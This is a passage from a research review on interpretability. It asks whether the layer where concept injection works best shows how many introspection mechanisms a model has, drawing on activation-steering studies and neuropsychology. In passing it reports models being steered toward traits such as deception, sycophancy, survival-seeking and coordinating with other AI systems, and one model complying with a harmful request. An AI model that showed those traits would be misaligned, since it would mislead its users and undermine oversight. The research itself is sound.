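The strengths may also have affected the results. Hahami and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength, so strength 5 always adds a vector of length 5. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so the same vector disturbs them less at later layers. Rubin and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 2.464 at layer 2 of this model, which makes a vector of length 5 about twice as long as a typical activation there. The sweep went up to strength 20, which partly compensates for this growth, but it did not adjust the strength for each layer.

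Localisation accuracy can also peak early in larger models. Godet (2025), in *Introspection via localization*, injected a concept vector at each layer of Gemma 3 27B and found the highest accuracy at the 18th of its 62 layers (29% depth), where the model was right on 49 of 50 predictions. Godet noticed that this was much earlier than the peak in Lindsey's Claude models and suggested that the cause was either model size or the difference between locating a thought and describing it. Macar and colleagues also swept Gemma 3 27B, but the best layer for their combined score was 37, and model size cannot explain this difference between two tasks in the same model.

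Godet's 98% is the highest score from a sweep over layers, so luck may have raised it slightly. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem in their localisation test. They tried strengths 1 to 8 at every layer in a range and used separate calibration data to choose the best combination of layer and strength.

### What a probe can read when the model answers wrongly

A low score at a given injection layer could mean that information about the injection never reached the end of the prompt, or that it did but the model failed to use it. Rubin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities in OLMo 3 32B by comparing the model's answers with those of their probe, again read at layer 24. They used an injection strength of 4 at both injection layers.

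| Injection layer | Model's own answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points but the probe's by only 16. So most of the time, the last token still contained enough information to find the altered sentence, but the model gave a wrong answer. A probe that Rubin and colleagues trained on shuffled labels reached only 12.0% accuracy, close to chance.

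The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model answered without any examples. Even so, the comparison rules out one simple explanation of the layer curve, that the model fails at layer 6 because the information about the location is gone.

Some of this information is present before training. With the same settings, the probe identified the altered sentence on 37.2% of trials in a version of OLMo with random initial weights. Attention can spread traces of a large disturbance to later tokens without any training. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model has developed a way of monitoring itself.

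The layer 0 result is also less precise than it sounds, because Rubin and colleagues tested only layers 0, 6, 16, 32 and 48. Accuracy drops by more than half between layers 0 and 6, and they did not test the layers in between. The best setting, layer 0 at strength 4, used the highest strength they tried, so a stronger injection might have done better. They chose this setting for their main results after looking at the sweep, although each of three ways of holding out part of the data led to the same choice.

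Their OLMo model was a base model, and Macar and colleagues found that base Gemma could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The two results do not conflict, because the OLMo result concerns localisation and the Gemma result concerns detection, but the models differ as well as the tasks.

### A signal that weakens in the last layers

Self-report can also fail after the model has registered an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5 Coder 32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about the injection. They always added the vector to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 simultaneously, and varied the layer at which they read the result rather than the injection layer.

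The logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection was greatest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. With the plainest prompt, an injection raised the final probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the injection the same but added a text that explained how a transformer could have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The final probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. If they had swept the injection layer with the plain prompt and scored only the written answers, they would probably have found values near zero at every layer.

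Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal in the middle layers, then fell again near the final layers. A zero in a layer sweep can therefore mean either that the model never detected the injection or that later layers suppressed its effect.

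The signal in Qwen2.5 Coder 32B may not be specific to injections, and part of it might be uncertainty. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked control questions with obvious answers, the model's responses hardly shifted. Its responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, they shifted more than its responses to the question about the injection did.

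Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results also make it harder to treat detection and identification as separate. To test identification, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for a number, so that the vector could not directly favour the right answer. Across 24 prompts, those that made the model more sensitive to injections also tended to help it identify the concept (r = 0.68). They interpret this as a sign that both abilities draw on a common capacity in this model. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

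### Which differences come from the task

| Study and model | Task | Tokens injected | Unit of strength | Best injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Detection; naming after a prefill | Question and answer | Multiple of the raw concept vector | Middle for detection, late for naming; 37 (60%) for detection with the right name |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | Detection; correct naming | Question and answer | Multiple of the raw concept vector | 30 (32%) for detection; 70 (74%) for naming |
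| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Detection; correct naming | Question and answer | Multiple of the raw concept vector | 30 (24%) for both |
| Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Locating one of ten sentences; comparing two strengths | One or two sentences | Length of the added vector | 2 (6%) for locating; 3 (9%) for comparing |
| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | Locating one of nine sentences | Words of one sentence | Multiple of a typical activation's length at that layer | 0, out of five layers tested |
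| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Detection; choosing from nine concepts | First exchange only | Multiple of a trained vector | Not swept; always layers 21 to 42 together |

The differences within Gemma 3 27B and within Qwen3 235B come from what the researchers asked or counted. This is clearest in Qwen, where scoring the same answers in two ways gives peaks at layers 30 and 70. Detection and naming therefore respond differently to the injection layer, at least in these models. The late peak in naming is probably due in large part to the vector's direct effect on the words the model writes.

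The cause of the gap between localisation and detection is harder to identify. Localisation worked best with injections in early layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, while detection usually peaks later. The gap appears within Gemma 3 27B, so it does not depend on comparing different models. But the two tasks involve injections on different tokens. In a localisation test, the vector is present only on one sentence, and attention has to carry its effects to the answer. In the usual detection test, the vector is also present on the question and while the model writes. Hahami and colleagues injected vectors on single sentences in both kinds of test, but a bias explained all of their yes-or-no results, so they had no real detection curve to compare with localisation.

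The best layer differs between models even when the task is essentially the same. For locating an altered sentence, it was layer 0 in OLMo 3 32B, layer 2 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 18th layer in Gemma 3 27B, a range of almost 30% of a model's depth. That range must come from the models, the vectors, their strengths or the choice of layers to test. Lindsey found two peaks in Claude Opus 4.1, slightly past halfway and about two thirds of the way through. These are closer together, but differences between models cannot explain the gap because both peaks come from a single model.

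## How far the best layer moves in ordinary steering tasks

Claude Opus 4.1's two best layers are at most about a sixth of the model's depth apart. Research on activation steering helps us judge whether that is a large shift, because it shows how far the best layer moves between tasks that involve no self-report. Like concept injection, steering adds a vector to the residual stream, but researchers use it to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more requests, and don't ask the model about the vector.

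Most of these studies compute their vectors by contrastive activation addition (CAA). The experimenter collects pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and averages the difference between their activations at a chosen layer:

v = average of [h(behaviour) − h(opposite)]

Two studies from late 2026 swept several behaviours in the same three models. The best layers for these behaviours were far apart in one study and nearly the same in the other.

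### Best layers far apart

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how a model's output responds to small changes in a steering vector. A tiny change along a few directions, which they call sharp, causes large and erratic swings in the output, while a change along flat directions barely affects it. They found these directions from the curvature of a loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the vector. To compare layers, they kept only the part of the CAA vector that lies along the flattest directions and rescaled it to the full vector's length.

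Their score is the probability that the first token of the answer is a target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, minus the probability that it is an opposite word. The anti-steer rate is the share of inputs on which this score is negative, averaged over ten strengths, so lower is better. The table gives the best layer for each behaviour, with the anti-steer rate at that layer in brackets.

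| Model | Positive sentiment | Sycophancy (disagreeing honestly) | Toxicity (replying respectfully) | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | 21 (0%) | 14 (50%) | 10 (36%) | 20 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 16 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (31%) |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 15 (47%) | 19 (59%) | 21 (66%) | 8 (25%) |

Within each model, the earliest and latest of these layers are 10 to 13 layers apart, or 31% to 41% of the model's depth. That is about twice the gap in Claude.

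But at six of these twelve best layers, the vector fails on at least half of the inputs, and for refusal in Qwen it fails on 71%. The vectors do carry some information, since random directions did even worse in most conditions, with failure rates of 60% to 86%. Still, when steering works poorly even at the best layer, that layer's position is weak evidence of where a behaviour is easiest to steer.

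Azizi and colleagues' choice of layers also caused some of the spread. They tested only three layers for each behaviour, and the three varied between behaviours. In Mistral, they tested layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal, so the two behaviours could not have had the same best layer. The same was true in Qwen for sentiment (layers 7, 14 and 21) and refusal (layers 10, 16 and 20).

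The first-token score for refusal is also doubtful, because its target word, "I", can begin either a refusal ("I can't help with that") or a compliant answer. Unsteered Mistral, for example, complied with one harmful request in an answer that began "I'd be happy to help". When Azizi and colleagues scored whole answers instead, using a CAA vector with only its sharp part removed, steering Qwen at layer 10 produced refusals on 98% of harmful requests, the highest rate at any layer they tested this way. Layer 10 is therefore a good place to steer refusal in Qwen, although the first-token score was highest at layer 20.

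### Best layers close together

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used ordinary CAA vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. He tested every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tried nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. He selected the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it.

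In Llama 2 7B, steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 for all seven behaviours, and at layer 13 for five of them. The best layers were 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 17 to 19 (of 28) in Qwen2.5 7B. Within each model, they spanned only 6% to 13% of the depth. The best layer varied more between models. For most behaviours, it was at about 42% of the depth in Llama 2 and Mistral but about 67% in Qwen.

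Both studies include sycophancy and refusal, so their best layers can be compared directly.

| Model | Sycophancy, Azizi and colleagues | Sycophancy, Raj | Refusal, Azizi and colleagues | Refusal, Raj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 13 | 8 | 13 |

The best layers reported in the two studies differ by two to six for the same model and nominally the same behaviour. In Mistral, the best layers for sycophancy and refusal are 11 apart in one study and the same in the other.

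The simplest reason is that in five of the six cases, Azizi and colleagues did not test the layer that Raj selected. They also restricted the CAA vector to flat directions, whereas Raj used the whole vector. Raj's score is the probability the model gives to the answer that matches the behaviour when it chooses between two answers, while theirs compares two possible opening words.

The two studies also treat strength differently. Azizi and colleagues multiplied each vector by the same set of numbers, whatever its length. Raj first rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length, so that a strength of 1 is an equally large push for every behaviour at that layer. It is still not an equal push at every layer, because activations differ in length too. He therefore also reports a relative strength:

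relative strength = |α| × (average vector length at the layer) ÷ (typical activation length at the layer)

In a separate test, Raj held this ratio at 0.2 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the other six. Averaged over the four models, the side effects were largest at 42% of the depth, where they were at least twice as large as at any of the six other depths he tested. This suggests that models are more sensitive to added vectors at some depths, whatever behaviour the vector represents. If so, behaviours would tend to have similar best layers even if they had little else in common.

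The narrow range may also be partly due to the test format. All seven of Raj's behaviours use two-answer questions, with vectors computed at the position of the answer. Lindsey's tasks vary much more, which could explain some of the shift in Claude.

### How flat the curves are near their peaks

A best layer means more if the neighbouring layers are clearly worse. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on this in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They wanted to avoid layer sweeps by predicting a good layer from the activations used to compute the vector.

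Their predictor, d′, measures how well a layer separates examples of a behaviour from examples of its opposite. They draw a line through the averages of the two groups and project every activation onto it, which gives each example a single number. Then:

d′ = (distance between the two group averages) ÷ (typical spread within a group)

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. If the group averages are −1 and +1 and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot.

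They tested five behaviours in three models, with layers 10 to 31 as candidates. For each behaviour they compared the layer with the highest d′ with the best layer from a full sweep. On multiple-choice questions, the d′ layer gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model. When the models wrote free answers, the result depended on which activations went into the vector:

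| Activations used for the vector | Median share of the best gain, highest-d′ layer | Best of the three highest-d′ layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

With vectors averaged over the response, an experimenter can thus typically get about nine tenths of the possible gain without a sweep. Sometimes d′ picks a layer that works almost as well as the best one, so the curve must be fairly flat between the two. When d′ picks the best layer, we can't infer the curve's shape from that result.

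In the multiple-choice tasks, the best layer can be only slightly better than other layers. The median difference in accuracy between the d′ layer and the best layer was 0.04, or two questions out of 50. At an accuracy of around 80%, the sampling error on 50 questions is about 6 percentage points, so a new set of questions could easily favour another layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was 20 for sycophancy and between 11 and 18 for the other behaviours. But steering for sycophancy at layer 20 raised accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.88, or one question out of 50.

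In some cases, the choice of layer affects the score. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.44 at the d′ layer and 0.97 at the best layer. With vectors from the last token of the response, the d′ layers for three behaviours in Qwen3.5 9B were between 24 and 30, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18.

These failures fit a result from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which compared steering with probing in three multimodal models. It reports that the best steering layer stayed between 48% and 74% of the model's depth, while the best layer for reading the same information with a probe ranged from 29% to 100%, so a layer can separate two groups of examples well and still be a poor place to intervene.

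In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For some concepts many combinations of layer and strength worked well, while for others a small change in either ruined the result. Concepts whose direction varied more from question to question tended to take longer to tune.

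They also had three language models score the same set of steered answers from Gemma 3 27B. All three judges gave the highest score to the same combination of layer and strength for only 9 of the 20 concepts, so the best setting for the other 11 depended on the judge. Some of this disagreement may concern strength rather than layer, and the settings that different judges preferred had similar scores.

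### Strength and the kind of behaviour

The best steering strength also varies between behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, always at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, most behaviours became more pronounced and then faded, but a few, mainly matters of style and format, benefited from stronger steering. Increasing the strength also made the answers steadily less coherent and less relevant.

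Success depended on the kind of behaviour. Personality traits such as extraversion reached an average score of 90.8 out of 100, undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy 71.3, and stock characters such as pirates 67.1. Public figures such as Marie Curie reached only 51.4, compared with 89.1 when the researchers instead told the model whom to imitate. The ranking partly changed in their separate experiment on steering strength, where stock characters and style cues reached the highest peaks and personality traits did less well, but public figures again came last.

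This matters for a layer sweep because a single strength may be about right for one behaviour and far too strong for another. The best layer would then partly depend on which layers still work at that strength. The best strength can also depend on how many examples a vector was built from. For a vegan persona, it rose with the number of examples. Bas and Novak did not vary the layer, and they acknowledge that some behaviours that seemed hard to steer might have been easier to steer at another layer.

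### One behaviour, many best layers

The best layer differs even between inputs that test the same behaviour. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) took 13 behaviours and found the best layer for each question. On average, it was 3.8 layers away from the best layer for the behaviour as a whole in Llama 2 7B (12% of the model's 32 layers) and 6.5 layers away in Qwen1.5 14B (16% of its 40 layers).

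Some of this variation must be accidental, since one of the 32 layers will always score highest on a given question, but not all of it is. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of a question. On new questions, steering at the predicted layer was 19% more effective in Llama 2 and 12% more effective in Qwen1.5 than steering at the fixed best layer for the behaviour. Steering at the actual best layer for each question would have been 55% and 86% more effective, respectively.

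They also built a tiny model to show that the best layer can depend on the input. It has four possible input tokens and three layers: one holds the token's vector, one transforms it, and one computes the logits. With suitable weights, steering works best at layer 1 for two of the tokens and at layer 2 for the other two, even though the same few components process all four tokens and the behaviour is the same for each.

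### How surprising the shift in Claude is

The size of the shift in Claude, a sixth of the model's depth, is not very surprising. It is somewhat larger than the range across Raj's seven behaviours in any one model, and much smaller than the range in Azizi and colleagues' study, where the choice of candidate layers exaggerated the spread. It is also close to the average distance between the best layer for a single question and the best layer for the behaviour that question tests. This last comparison understates how unusual the shift is, because averages over 50 trials should vary less than results for single questions.

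Other features of the Claude result are harder to dismiss. In ordinary steering each behaviour has its own vector, which is another reason the best layer might differ between behaviours, but Lindsey's naming and prefill tasks use the same vectors. The best layer for naming also did not work for the prefill task, so the difference between the two curves is more than a slight reordering of several good layers. The steering studies make it likely that a real difference of this kind has an ordinary explanation, but they do not show that the difference is noise.

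Researchers who steer ordinary behaviours rarely use best layers to count mechanisms. They mostly treat the layer as a setting to tune, and when they do interpret it, they make weaker claims. Azizi and colleagues, for instance, suggest that different behaviours become separable from surface features of the text at different depths. Researchers also have less reason to count mechanisms for these behaviours, because hardly anyone supposes that refusal and sycophancy share one. Whether self-report has a single mechanism is still an open question, so a shift in its best layer looks like relevant evidence.

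Counting mechanisms by best layer would also give strange results. If each distinct best layer in Raj's study stood for one mechanism, the same seven behaviours would have three mechanisms in Llama 2, four in Llama 3.1, two in Mistral and three in Qwen2.5. Refusal and hallucination would share a mechanism in all four models. Sycophancy would also share that mechanism in Mistral and Qwen2.5, but not in either Llama model.

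## Does a different best layer mean a different mechanism?

Counting mechanisms by best layer gives odd results for ordinary steering, so the same inference needs a closer look for self-report. Lindsey does not spell out the steps from the two best layers in Claude Opus 4.1 to the conclusion that self-report involves several mechanisms. For the naming and prefill tasks, which are the most alike, the argument needs three premises:

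1. Injections work best about two thirds of the way through the model in the naming task, and slightly past the middle in the prefill task.
2. This difference is a real property of the model, and did not come from chance or from the scoring.
3. If a single mechanism supported both tasks, both would have the same best layer.

It follows that no single mechanism supports both tasks.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Premise 1 states the result, and premise 2 depends on the number of trials and on how the experimenter picks a peak. Premise 3 is the only one that connects layers to mechanisms, and the sweep does not test it.

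Lindsey reasons in the reverse direction, from the shared best layer of the injected-thought and naming tasks to shared mechanisms. This inference does not follow from premise 3. It needs the separate premise that different mechanisms would have different best layers.

### How one component can have two best layers

Premise 3 would be plausible if an injection acted directly on the mechanism. But the experimenter adds the vector somewhere in the residual stream, and its effects then have to reach a component that responds to the concept and influences the answer. Call this component the reader. A simple model of the score in a sweep has three factors:

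score(L) = quality(L) × share(L) × response

Quality is how well the vector computed at layer L represents the concept. Share is the fraction of the injected signal that reaches the reader. Response is how strongly the reader changes the answer for a given amount of signal. The factors multiply because the injection has no effect if any of them is zero. This simplifies real models, where, for example, a very strong signal can garble the answer, but the three factors are enough to test premise 3.

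Suppose a model has one reader, in layer 45, and two tasks depend on it with a response of 1. The experimenter tests layers 20, 30, 40 and 50, where the vector's quality is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0.

In task A, the experimenter adds the vector at the token where the model begins its answer. The vector stays in the residual stream at that position, so it reaches the reader if it is added before layer 45. In task B, the experimenter adds the vector to earlier tokens, and an attention head in layer 35 copies their content to the answer token. That head cannot copy a vector added after layer 35.

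| Injection layer | Quality | Share, task A | Score, task A | Share, task B | Score, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Task A peaks at layer 40 and task B at layer 30, and an injection at layer 40 has no effect on task B. Claude's results look much like this, but in this case both tasks use the same reader. Neither task peaks at layer 45, where the reader is, or at layer 50, where the vector is best.

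In a real model, many heads copy information and the signal fades gradually, so the cut-offs would be less sharp. The score keeps rising as long as injecting one layer later improves the vector's quality by a larger percentage than it reduces the share. If moving from layer 30 to layer 31 improves the quality by 5% and lowers the share by 2%, layer 31 is better. The peak comes where the two percentages are equal. So two tasks can have different peaks just because they lose the signal at different rates.

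Premise 3 does hold in the special case where the vector from each layer is equally good for both tasks, the share of the signal that reaches the reader changes with the layer in the same way for both, and each task's score rises whenever that share rises.

The share seems to matter in practice. With late injections, for example, Qwen3 235B mentioned the concept much less often if the vector was removed before it answered.

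In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion to Lindsey's from a layer curve. They inferred that Llama 3.1 8B locates injections with the general-purpose processes that handle ordinary text, and has no specialised circuit for introspection. After an injection at layer 2, 59% of the model's 1,024 attention heads pointed to the altered sentence more often than chance, so the signal had many possible routes. But without ablations, their data don't rule out a specialised circuit.

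### The two Claude tasks with the same injected tokens

In the worked example, the peaks differ because the experimenter adds the vector to different tokens. That could also explain why the peaks differ between Lindsey's injected-thought and prefill tasks, but not between the naming and prefill tasks, where the injection and its effects are identical until the answer begins. The model must use those effects differently in these two tasks once it starts to answer.

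One possible cause of the difference in best layer is an extra step in the prefill task. To name the concept, the model has to move it from the sentence to the start of the answer. In the prefill task, the model gives its verdict several tokens later, after the prefilled word and the user's question. If the verdict depends on what the model was about to say, the concept has to move to the start of the answer and then from there to the verdict. The second move has to happen in a later layer than the first, so the prefill task leaves fewer layers for the first.

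Suppose that heads in layers 35 and 45 can copy the concept from the sentence to the start of the answer. A head in layer 42 then carries it from there to the position of the verdict, where a reader in layer 48 responds to it. If the experimenter injects the concept at layer 30, the head in layer 35 copies it in time for both tasks. If they inject it at layer 40, only the head in layer 45 can copy it. The model can still name the concept, but the copy arrives three layers too late for the head in layer 42 to carry it to the verdict. Given the qualities in the table, naming gets the scores of task A and the prefill task gets those of task B.

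The model could still use a single reader for both tasks, because a transformer applies the same components at every token position. The reader in layer 48 would act at the start of the answer in one task and at the verdict in the other.

Such an account is possible, but it has to explain why heads don't attend directly to the sentence when the model gives its verdict. Naming works with an injection two thirds of the way through the model, so some heads after that layer must still attend to the sentence. The same heads could do so at the verdict, without going through the start of the answer. Perhaps they don't because what an attention head attends to depends on the current token, and "Did you mean to say that?" doesn't direct them to the sentence. But then the two questions use different heads, which is part of what Lindsey means by different mechanisms.

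Second, only the vector for the prefilled word makes Claude disown that word less often, so some component must compare the concept with the word in the text. Naming the concept doesn't require this comparison. Even the most unified account therefore needs a component that only the prefill task uses.

It is less likely that the two-thirds layer failed in the prefill task because the injection was too weak or too strong. Lindsey tried five strengths, and at least one would probably have had some effect. Middle-layer vectors could also contain more of what the prefill task needs. The peaks would then differ because of the vectors, and we could infer little from the sweep about the number of readers.

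### How two mechanisms can share a best layer

Two tasks can also have the same best layer without sharing a mechanism, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose that tasks C and D both use injection at the answer token, but C depends on a detector in layer 45 and D on an unrelated detector in layer 48. With the same four injection layers and the same vectors, both tasks score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so both peak at layer 40.

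A finer sweep would distinguish these two tasks, because an injection at layer 46 works only for task D. But if the vector's quality peaked at layer 40 and then dropped quickly, both tasks would still peak at layer 40 in a sweep of every layer, even with detectors as far apart as layers 45 and 60.

This may be what happens in Claude's injected-thought and naming tasks, which differ in so many other ways that their shared best layer is a little surprising. If Claude's concept vectors are at their best about two thirds of the way through the model, any task that can still use a vector added there would tend to peak there. The shared peak would then come from the vectors. The prefill task would be an exception because it needs the concept earlier.

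### Double dissociations in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. They infer how the healthy mind is organised from the pattern of abilities people lose after a brain injury. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two well-known patients. HM could not form new long-term memories after surgery on both temporal lobes, but he could still repeat a list of six digits. KF could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, but he formed new long-term memories normally.

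This is a double dissociation, because each patient fails at a task the other can do. It was evidence against the dominant theory of the 1960s that everything had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

One patient alone would have been weaker evidence. In a 1988 book, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern doesn't imply separate systems for the two. Shallice calls it a resource artefact, meaning that damage leaves a single system with less capacity and the harder task fails first.

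He shows that even opposite patterns in two patients can be a resource artefact. For example, performance on one task may hold up under mild damage but collapse under severe damage, while performance on the other declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient may then do better on the first task and a severely damaged patient on the second, although both have damage to the same system. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task. If patient A does better than patient B on one task and worse on the other, a difference in remaining capacity can't explain both results, provided that more capacity never makes performance worse.

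But this stricter pattern does not prove separate systems exist either. Two tasks may use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. Shallice also points out that one patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would say the brain has a separate system for each angle. The same may be true of layers, since two tasks can depend on different points along one continuous process.

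Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. All its connections processed both concrete words, such as "bread", and abstract words, such as "justice", so neither kind had a separate component. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections that led from spelling towards meaning mainly impaired abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections that then refined the meaning did more harm to concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which let the refining connections correct a poor first attempt at the meaning but also made these words more dependent on those connections.

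The dissociation in Plaut's network revealed a real difference between the roles of the two sets of connections, but it would be a mistake to assume that one set is for concrete words and the other for abstract words. Likewise, two best layers in Claude may reveal two stages of processing, but they don't show that each stage is used for only one kind of self-report.

### A pattern that rules out a single process

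Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They propose looking instead for a *reversed association*, in which one change of conditions moves performance on both tasks in the same direction, and another improves performance on one task and worsens it on the other. A single process could not produce this pattern if both scores always rose with its efficiency.

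The worked example contains a reversed association. Moving the injection from layer 20 to layer 30 raises both scores, while moving it from layer 30 to layer 40 raises task A from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers task B from 0.5 to 0. The scores can change in opposite directions even with only one reader, because they depend on both the quality of the vector and the share that reaches the reader, which vary separately. In this setting, a reversed association shows that more than one quantity affects the scores, but one of those quantities may be the share that reaches a shared component.

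Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) showed in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association excludes a single process if each score changes in a consistent direction with each process. Even under the strictest assumptions they considered, it does not exclude two independent processes, whether the tasks share one of those processes or both.

They also show that two processes can produce the pattern when one completely determines the other. In their example, the second process equals −p², where p is the first, and a task's score is the sum of the two:

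score = p − p²

The score rises until p reaches 0.5, then falls to zero at p = 1. Concept injection could behave similarly if p stood for the strength of the signal and p² for the disruption it causes. If disruption hardly affected a second task, scores on that task would keep improving while scores on the first fell, even though the experimenter had changed only one variable.

Claude's naming and prefill tasks clearly show a single dissociation, because an injection at the two-thirds layer works for naming but not for the prefill. Naming also works better at the two-thirds layer than at the middle layer, while the prefill task works better at the middle layer. This crossover meets Shallice's stricter test if both differences are larger than chance would produce. A full double dissociation would also need an injection that changes the prefill answers but does not affect naming, and Lindsey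 does not describe one.

The crossover rules out the simple explanation that the prefill task is just harder, because a harder task that needed more of the same signal would work best at the same layer as naming. There is probably also a reversed association, since both tasks should improve as the injection moves from the first layers to the middle. But the worked example produces both patterns with a single reader, so neither can establish that Claude has two readers.

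### How much the Claude result should count

Davies argues that neuropsychologists should not treat a double dissociation as proof, and that most of them never did. They use it as ordinary evidence, which favours whichever explanation makes it more likely. For the Claude result, this reasoning gives:

new odds = old odds × P(different best layers if several mechanisms) ÷ P(different best layers if one mechanism)

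Premise 3 amounts to assuming that different best layers would have zero probability if there were only one mechanism. If they instead had a probability of 0.8 with several mechanisms and 0.5 with one, someone who began with even odds should end up about 62% confident that there are several. If the second probability were 0.05, that person should be about 94% confident. These numbers are illustrative, but the worked example and the spread of best layers in ordinary steering both suggest that the probability with one mechanism is well above zero.

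In other cases, a double dissociation could be strong evidence. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. They attribute these to the extremes of normal variation between damaged networks. Davies reports that Plunkett and Bandelow later damaged one network at random in 13,720 ways. By their strictest definition of a dissociation, 126 still handled regular verbs but failed on irregular ones, and only one did the opposite.

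Davies puts the chance of a double dissociation in such a network at about 1.3 in a million. If networks with two routes produced double dissociations more often than that, observing one would be evidence for two routes, perhaps strong evidence. No one has a comparable estimate of how often a single mechanism in a language model would produce two best layers.

Lindsey also mentions earlier work in which he and colleagues found that a model's process for recognising whether it knows an entity seems to be separate from its processes for retrieving facts about that entity. This gives some reason to expect narrow circuits for self-report before we look at any sweep. His general view may therefore be right even if the two best layers add little support to it.

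### An earlier case: where to edit a fact

Researchers who edit facts in language models have run into a related problem. Their methods change a model's weights so that it completes a sentence differently, for example by placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME's developers chose which layer to edit with this well-known method by first looking for the layers where models appear to store facts, since these seemed obviously the best ones to edit.

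Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this with 652 factual sentences that GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model could no longer complete it correctly, then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. The more a layer's activations restored the correct answer, the more information about the fact they took that layer to contain. They then used ROME to edit the same facts at different layers.

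At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that layer, with little left at the others for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and goals, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when they edited the model to give the correct answer despite the same noise, a task that closely resembles tracing.

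Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the model's answer. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered over many others.

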